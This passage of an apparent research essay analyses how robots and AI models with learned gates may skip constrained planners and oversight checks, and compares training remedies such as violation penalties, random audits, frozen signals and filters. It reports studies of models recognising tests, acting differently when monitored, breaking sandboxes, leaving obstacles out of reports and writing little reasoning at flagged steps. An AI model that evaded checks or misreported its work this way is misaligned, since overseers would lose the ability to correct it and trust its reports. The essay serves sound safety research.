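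This method could help tell strategic evasion from habit. An engineer could train probes to predict where the planner will take over, then edit the robot's internal state so that it represents a takeover on a bridge where none has ever happened. If the robot changes its route to avoid the bridge, a representation of the takeover is influencing its behaviour. The engineer would still have to find out whether the network also represents what the takeover prevents.

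### Other places where the planning could happen

A gate might be built on rational metareasoning, the theory of when a computation is worth its time. This requires estimating what a computation will achieve before performing it, so the gate would try to predict what the planner will return. If it learned to predict that the planner will send the robot round by road, it could skip the call exactly where the constraint matters. Its designers might consider this good engineering, since the gate is meant to predict which calls are useless. Such a gate would crudely represent what the planner prevents, but it would be evading the check only if it skipped the call because of that representation.

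Even the constrained planner could contribute to avoidance. Suppose its search ends at the south entrance, four minutes away, and a learned critic estimates that the rest of the trip will take three minutes, because deliveries usually finish that soon after the robot arrives there. The planner compares the total of seven minutes with nine minutes by road and heads south. None of its predicted states lies in the yard, so no guardrail cost applies. At the entrance, the gating network leaves the reactive policy in charge, and the robot crosses the yard. This isn't strategic evasion, because the search did not account for the gating network, though the outcome is the same.

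The system may also evade oversight without planning to at runtime, because the search that produced this behavior happened during training. A policy found by an evolution strategy can look carefully thought out, as an insect's camouflage does.

This last answer explains the damage but not how a policy could respond to a check it has never met. Training adapts a policy to the checks present during training, so the result is a habit or conditional avoidance. Responding to a new check on the first encounter would still require some form of planning at run time, or very broad generalisation from a wide range of earlier checks. Of the possibilities here, internal planning has the best experimental support, but only in small games.

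The puzzle is less severe for language models, because a model that skips its written reasoning still performs a great deal of computation for every word. AISI found that some recent models can solve fairly hard problems without writing out their steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December study. A missing chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that no reasoning took place, though solving a problem silently isn't the same as planning to avoid a check.

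### Evaluation awareness in 2026

The evidence from current commercial models is mostly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

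AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, 凤凰网科技 reports. If the difference is that they avoid a check, that is a sign of conditional avoidance, but it doesn't by itself show why they avoid it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the AISI article, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

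Anthropic's own results from November are mixed. The company rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, though not necessarily all of it, since Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training and reviews of internal use.

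A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for saying too little about how noticing a test changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, Mythos 5.2 scored high on evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a concrete choice. That choice might be harmless, such as remarking that a scenario looks artificial, or it might be to behave better than usual. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell from the 43% how much the safety results depend on the model's awareness.

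### Obstacles that models leave out

OpenAI's latest models sometimes give incomplete accounts of their work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked them, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They also took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models' system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes their results on most alignment tests as similar to GPT-6 Astra's.

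Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an intermediate version, partly because it was less reliable when explaining what it had done. So the company does treat this kind of failure as a serious reason to stop a release.

When a model leaves an obstacle out of its report, the omission matters because people use the report to decide whether to check the model's work, much as a gate uses an uncertainty signal to decide whether to invoke planning. Training that rewards complete-sounding reports can discourage a model from mentioning missing files, even if it has no plan to mislead anyone. The accidental penalty on Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning had a comparable effect. Ordinary instructions reduce the omissions, which fits a bad habit at least as well as a determined attempt to hide something.

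A model's ability to evade monitoring when told to is different from its tendency to do so unprompted. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that its evidence of the model's ability to evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

None of these findings involves a separate constrained planner, so none demonstrates that a system has strategically avoided one. They make it plausible that a large language model can recognise a check, but they are much weaker evidence that such a model has a lasting goal the check obstructs.

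### A narrow gate and a general model

Strategic evasion is arguably beyond the gates that engineers have built for planners. Labiosa and Hanna's gate, for example, has no access to the planner's rules or where they apply. Reward could easily bias it against planning, but it lacks the information to learn a representation of what the planner would prevent.

OpenAI's GPT-5 router, a narrow gate in a commercial product, could likewise learn to send too many requests to the fast model if users preferred quick answers. That would be a fault worth correcting, but there is no reason to suspect it would be deliberate.

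The case for concern starts with OpenAI's stated intention, in the GPT-5 system card, to merge the router and the models it chose between into one. A single model that writes its own mode token reads the whole request first, and its decision to think draws on everything it has learned. Its training text probably includes descriptions of monitors, safety tests and perhaps systems like itself. Such a model quite likely has knowledge of the gate and some ability to plan, so the main uncertainty is whether it has a goal that evading oversight would serve.

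Models decide for themselves how much reasoning to write for each action, and in AISI's tests on rule-breaking, some wrote hardly any at the step that investigators later flagged, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A strategic model might do that, but so might a model that treats the step as routine, or one whose training rewarded short answers. In other cases, the models reasoned about whether an action counted as cheating and then went ahead, so more reasoning would not always have helped.

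The worry would apply more directly to a robot whose general model decides when to call a planner with guardrail costs. The robot model OneTwoVLA already generates its own mode tokens, but it learned to do so from labels and has no such planner. If developers trained a more general model of this kind on task reward and gave it a planner whose rules lowered that reward, the sceptic's argument about missing knowledge would no longer hold.

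## Training and design choices that change the incentive

Training can reduce planner calls by four routes: changing the gate's decision, lowering the uncertainty signal, steering the robot towards states where the gate selects the reactive policy, or changing the policy so that it doesn't trigger the gate in the robot's current state. Engineers can block some of these routes in at least six ways, but most of these leave other routes open.

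### Charging for violations in both modes

The most direct change is to deduct reward for every constraint violation, whichever mode produced it. In the earlier example, the reactive policy earns 10 points by crossing the school yard and the constrained planner earns 7.5. If the deduction for each crossing is more than 2.5 points, calling the planner earns the higher reward.

The charge also affects the choice of route. Excluding computing time, the robot scored −6 by crossing from the north entrance without a takeover, −7 by crossing from the south and −9 by road. A charge above 3 points makes the road the best route, so the robot gains nothing from heading south or from having networks that agree. If the robot learns this route in training, it also avoids the yard when the planner is switched off.

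Penalizing crossings, not only accidents, helps. In the earlier example, most training runs contained none of the 1-in-1,000 accidents that carried a 10,000-point penalty. A 10-point penalty per crossing is the same on average, and it would appear in the data at every crossing.

To penalise violations that occur while the planner is off, something has to detect them. This can take little compute, because noticing that the robot is in a yard requires no search. LeCun's cost module already scores the current state in the reactive mode. The penalty has no effect on violations that the sensors miss or on hazards that no constraint covers, and training may favour routes where these occur.

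Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, tested a reward of this kind. At each step an agent either acts or asks, and an overseer either trusts the agent or steps in. The overseer can change the action only if the agent asked, so a skipped request removes the check, as a skipped planner call does. Both receive the reward

r = −λ·[unsafe action] − c₁·[agent asked] − c₂·[overseer stepped in]

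where each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The first term applies whether or not the agent asked.

In a small grid world, researchers placed lava across the route that a frozen policy had learned to follow. The penalties were 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, and 0.05 for every step. The overseer had no information about the goal and picked random moves that avoided the lava. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, while the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%.

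Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks with tools such as email and payment services. On test tasks, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. Unlike most experiments on learned gates, this one included checks that could lower the task reward. In a task about giving guests access to a smart lock, finishing earned 30 points and stopping after a check earned 6. The agent still learned to ask because the designers had penalized violations heavily enough.

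These are good results for the gate's decision, but the tasks were simple. Each had 7 to 10 states, and the designers had marked the risky ones in advance. The underlying policy was frozen in the grid-world experiment, so it couldn't show whether a policy in training would look for unmarked risks.

### Training the gate on labels

Another approach is to keep task reward out of the gate's training and teach it from labelled examples. *Ask on Demand* (2026) does this for teams of language-model agents that work on the same task in parallel. An agent can propose a question to a teammate, and a separate gate with 0.6 billion parameters approves or denies it. The labels come from paired outcomes:

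1. The researchers restore the whole team to its state just before a proposed question.
2. They continue the run 5 to 20 times with the question approved, and equally often with it denied. Both versions handle later questions by the same random rule.
3. The label is "approve" if approval raises the team's average score. If the scores are equal, the label is "approve" only if approval reduces the remaining computation. Otherwise it is "deny".

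On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps, teams of three agents completed 62.8% of tasks with the trained gate. They completed 56.7% when every question went through, which took slightly more computation, and 53.9% when they couldn't communicate.

When a gate is trained on reward, one problem is that if it rarely calls the planner, it gets little evidence about what calls are worth. Paired outcomes solve this because every label compares both options. But the labels count only score and computation, so they would not help with a constraint. At the school yard, the constrained planner's route scores 2 points less than crossing, even before computing time is counted, so an accurate label would always be "deny" and the gate would learn to skip the planner.

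An engineer could fix this by comparing violations first, then score, then computation. The labels would again have to count crossings, because 20 runs would miss a 1-in-1,000 accident 98% of the time. The method also requires rerunning the same situation many times, which is easy in a simulator but very hard on a street.

An older robotics method already uses labels that count only violations. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a "safety critic" to estimate the risk that a proposed action leads to a violation:

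Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. When Q exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The critic learns partly from examples of violations collected in advance, and never from task reward. By the paper's measure, the method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

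Training the gate on labels removes only the gate's own incentive to avoid the constrained planner. If the gate relies on an uncertainty signal from the reactive policy, training can still lower that signal. The policy can also adapt to the gate. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the action that the task policy proposed, even when the recovery policy acted, so that the task policy learns which proposals lead to takeovers. However, the task policy could also learn where the critic underestimates risk. A learning rule that ignores takeovers would avoid this, but the policy would then keep proposing actions that lead to them.

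### Freezing the uncertainty signal

An engineer can keep lost reward from lowering the uncertainty signal by computing the signal in a separate model with frozen weights. This makes du/dθ zero, so the feedback term disappears from the equation.

At the junction in the earlier example, the policy at first took the shortcut 60% of the time, which gave an entropy of 0.67. If a frozen copy of that policy supplies the signal, the entropy stays at 0.67 and the planner keeps running even after the acting policy becomes 95% certain of the shortcut. Freezing also protects against overconfidence that develops later.

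However, a frozen signal doesn't fall when it should. If the acting policy learns to take the road, the gate still calls the planner and loses half a point for computing time on each delivery. Engineers will be tempted to replace the frozen copy with a newer one, which could bring in any overconfidence the newer policy has learned. They would need to check the new copy for signal suppression first.

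The frozen model can also be wrong from the start, because networks that agreed on a dangerous route before freezing will still agree on it afterwards. Freezing the model also leaves most other ways of avoiding constrained planning available. A trained gate can learn to ignore the signal, the robot can still head for the south entrance, where the frozen signal is low, and developers can raise the threshold when they select for return.

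The argument for freezing is mostly mathematical. Google's policy of not training against its monitors is based on the same idea, and the accidents at Google and Anthropic suggest that the separation between training and monitoring is easy to break by mistake.

### Random checks

Tax authorities can deter cheating without auditing everyone by auditing a few returns and fining the people who cheated. A similar scheme would randomly select a fixed share of the cases where the system skips the planner and run the planner on them anyway. If the planner rejects the action the reactive policy is about to take, the system receives a penalty.

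Let G be the gain from a skipped call, ρ the share of skipped calls that the engineer checks, and F the penalty. Skipping stops paying when

ρF > G, or F > G/ρ

With the earlier gain of 2.5 points and a checking rate of 5%, the penalty must exceed 50 points. The next table shows how this minimum changes with the checking rate. Each planner run takes computing time worth 0.5 points.

| Share of skipped calls checked | Penalty must exceed | Average computing time per skipped call |
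|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 points | 0.005 points |
| 5% | 50 points | 0.025 points |
| 20% | 12.5 points | 0.1 points |

Checking fewer calls saves computing time but makes the penalty larger and rarer, so training is noisier. Even checking 5% of skipped calls gives the gate evidence quickly, because the chance that 100 skipped calls contain no check is about 0.6%.

Without the penalty, random calls to the planner provide data but do not change the gate's preference. If the planner takes control on a random 5% of steps, the gate keeps learning how much reward the planner earns and can detect when a better planner is installed. This is useful if the reward includes the harm, but otherwise the extra data only confirm that skipping the planner earns 2.5 points more.

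The penalty can affect all four routes if the whole system is trained on it and the learning rule responds to it. The robot that heads for the south entrance skips the planner there, so it faces the same chance of a check. Crossing the yard saves at most 3 minutes over the road, so a penalty above 60 points would make the road the best choice from either entrance. The comparison run has to extend far enough ahead to include the crossing. The system must also be unable to tell in advance which steps the engineer will check, because otherwise it could learn to behave well only on those steps.

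Random checks also train the system to satisfy the planner, even where the planner is wrong. If the map shows a school yard where there is now a public street, the penalty teaches the robot to avoid the street. A policy might also learn actions that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe. Comparison runs used to set the penalty can't independently measure safety, so the engineer needs a second random sample that never enters training.

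### Rewarding correct handovers

A designer can reward good calls to the planner instead of penalizing bad decisions to skip it. The clearest evidence for this is only analogous, because it comes from agents that can ask a person for help.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could ask for this information through a tool that simulated a knowledgeable colleague. The tool provided it if the question targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

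Given all the information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. When they had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved 1% to 39%. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) reported a best result of around 30% with the asking tool. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now.

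Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective or made something up in 20 of the failed database attempts that the researchers classified. In 9 of these, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An accurate uncertainty signal helps little unless the decision to hand over depends on it.

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with a reward for asking well:

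- A question that targets a gap earns 0.3 points.
- An irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1 points.
- At the end, the model earns the share of gaps that it asked about, or zero if it found none.

The zero reward is meant to prevent policies that never ask, but it is redundant because the share of gaps found is already zero when the model finds none. Such policies fail because the model earns reward only by asking, not by solving the task. In a task with four gaps, a new question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap, so the reward favours asking even when the model is unsure that the question is relevant.

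For tasks that the model had not seen, *HiL Bench* gives the results before and after training. The asking score combines the share of gaps that the model asked about with the share of its questions that were relevant, so a model can't score well by asking about everything.

| Tasks | Asking score before | Asking score after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
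| Programming | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model solved only about four more database tasks and two more programming tasks, out of 30 each. The improvement in asking is more convincing. Training on one type of task also improved asking on the other, which suggests that the model learned something about when to ask that isn't specific to databases.

Training good handovers to a constrained planner is probably harder than these results suggest, because the colleague in the benchmark never forbids anything. Asking the colleague helps the agent finish the task, whereas calling a constrained planner can lower the task reward. A reward for handing over to the planner would have to exceed that loss, which is 2.5 points in the yard example. Designers would also have to define a correct call, such as one in which the planner rejects the policy's intended action.

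A bonus for correct handovers can lead a robot to seek out situations that earn it. If a correct handover earns 4 points, the robot scores −9 + 4 = −5 by driving to the north entrance, proposing to cross and letting the planner send it round by road. This is better than any other option, so the robot would go to the yard only to collect the bonus. The benchmark avoids this because each task has a fixed number of gaps. For a robot that chooses its own route, a penalty for bad skips is probably safer than a bonus for good calls.

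Separate rewards for the mode token and for "I don't know" also changed how language models chose a mode and decided whether to answer, but a reward can encourage a behavior too much. One model stopped answering altogether, and a gate trained on a handover reward could similarly end up calling the planner almost every time.

### Putting the constraints outside both modes

If a separate filter blocks unsafe actions in both modes, the gate no longer decides whether the constraints apply. The filter keeps the reactive policy out of the yard, so the policy takes the road and earns 8 points, while the constrained planner earns 7.5 after the deduction for computing time. The gate still skips the planner, but doing so now only saves the half point for computing time and puts nobody at greater risk.

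A filter is probably the best choice for simple rules. A digital fence around each school yard requires a map and a position sensor, and a speed limit requires even less. There is also more evidence for filters than for the other choices. For example, the learned filter on the simulated humanoid robot prevented nearly all violations with little loss of return, though that system had no gate or planner.

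Other rules are hard to enforce this way. A filter must run at every step, which leaves little time to look ahead. If a lane's only exit leads through an off-limits yard, a planner can detect this before the robot enters the lane, but a simple fence stops the robot at the far end, where it may block traffic. Thananjeyan and colleagues also point out that earlier filters relied on either an approximate model of how the system moves or precisely stated constraints. Both can be very hard to supply for a robot that works from camera images.

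Designers may have to put the quick checks in a filter and leave the long-range constraints to the planner. The gate then still has an incentive to avoid calling the planner when those long-range constraints apply. The robot can also learn to exploit any gaps in the filter, and a policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

These choices change the system's reward or what it can do. A theoretical alternative is to make the system uncertain about its objective, so that it expects accepting a check to be worthwhile.

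Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what it is. The robot is considering an action with utility U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and leave the person free to switch it off. If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, the robot's gain from waiting is

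Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, because the person's decision then prevents some mistakes.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. The assistant's estimate of the booking's utility is uniform between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance the person approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

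A constrained planner could take the person's place if the agent treated each rejection as evidence that its route was worse than it had estimated. A gate trained on a fixed reward doesn't do this, because it has no uncertainty about the reward and a rejected route just earns less.

The main objection is that the incentive to ask disappears as the assistant's uncertainty does. If the assistant thinks the utility of booking lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. A penalty of more than half a point for asking would make it stop. Neth calculates that the assistant also does better to book without asking if the person's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

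An agent can also become more certain without using the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from other sources and only then decide. Losing the incentive to keep the switch would be fairly harmless if the agent had become certain of the right objective. But designers make agents uncertain about the objective because they can't write down the right reward, and Neth points out that the right starting beliefs may be just as hard to specify. A robot that starts out nearly certain that nobody minds it crossing school yards, for example, has little reason to accept a check on that decision.

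In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to accept the off switch but less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the incentive problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference. Most gates trained on reward are closer to this agent than to the robot in the off-switch game.

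### Which routes each choice closes

The table compares the six design choices. The comparison assumes that charges, penalties and bonuses are large enough and are applied in training the whole system, that the learning rule responds to them, and that any labels take constraint violations into account.

| Choice | Gate's decision | Uncertainty signal | Choice of states | Shape of the policy | Main weakness |
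|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge violations in both modes | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Violations that nobody detects |
| Train the gate on labels | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Needs reruns or examples of violations |
| Freeze the signal | Open | Closed | Open | Partly closed | Calls continue after the policy improves |
| Check at random, with a penalty | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Errors in the planner's constraints and predictions |
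| Reward correct handovers | Closed | Closed | Reversed, since the robot may seek handovers | Closed | Needless handovers |
| Enforce constraints outside both modes | Closed | Closed | Closed except for gaps in the filter | Closed except for gaps in the filter | Long-range constraints |
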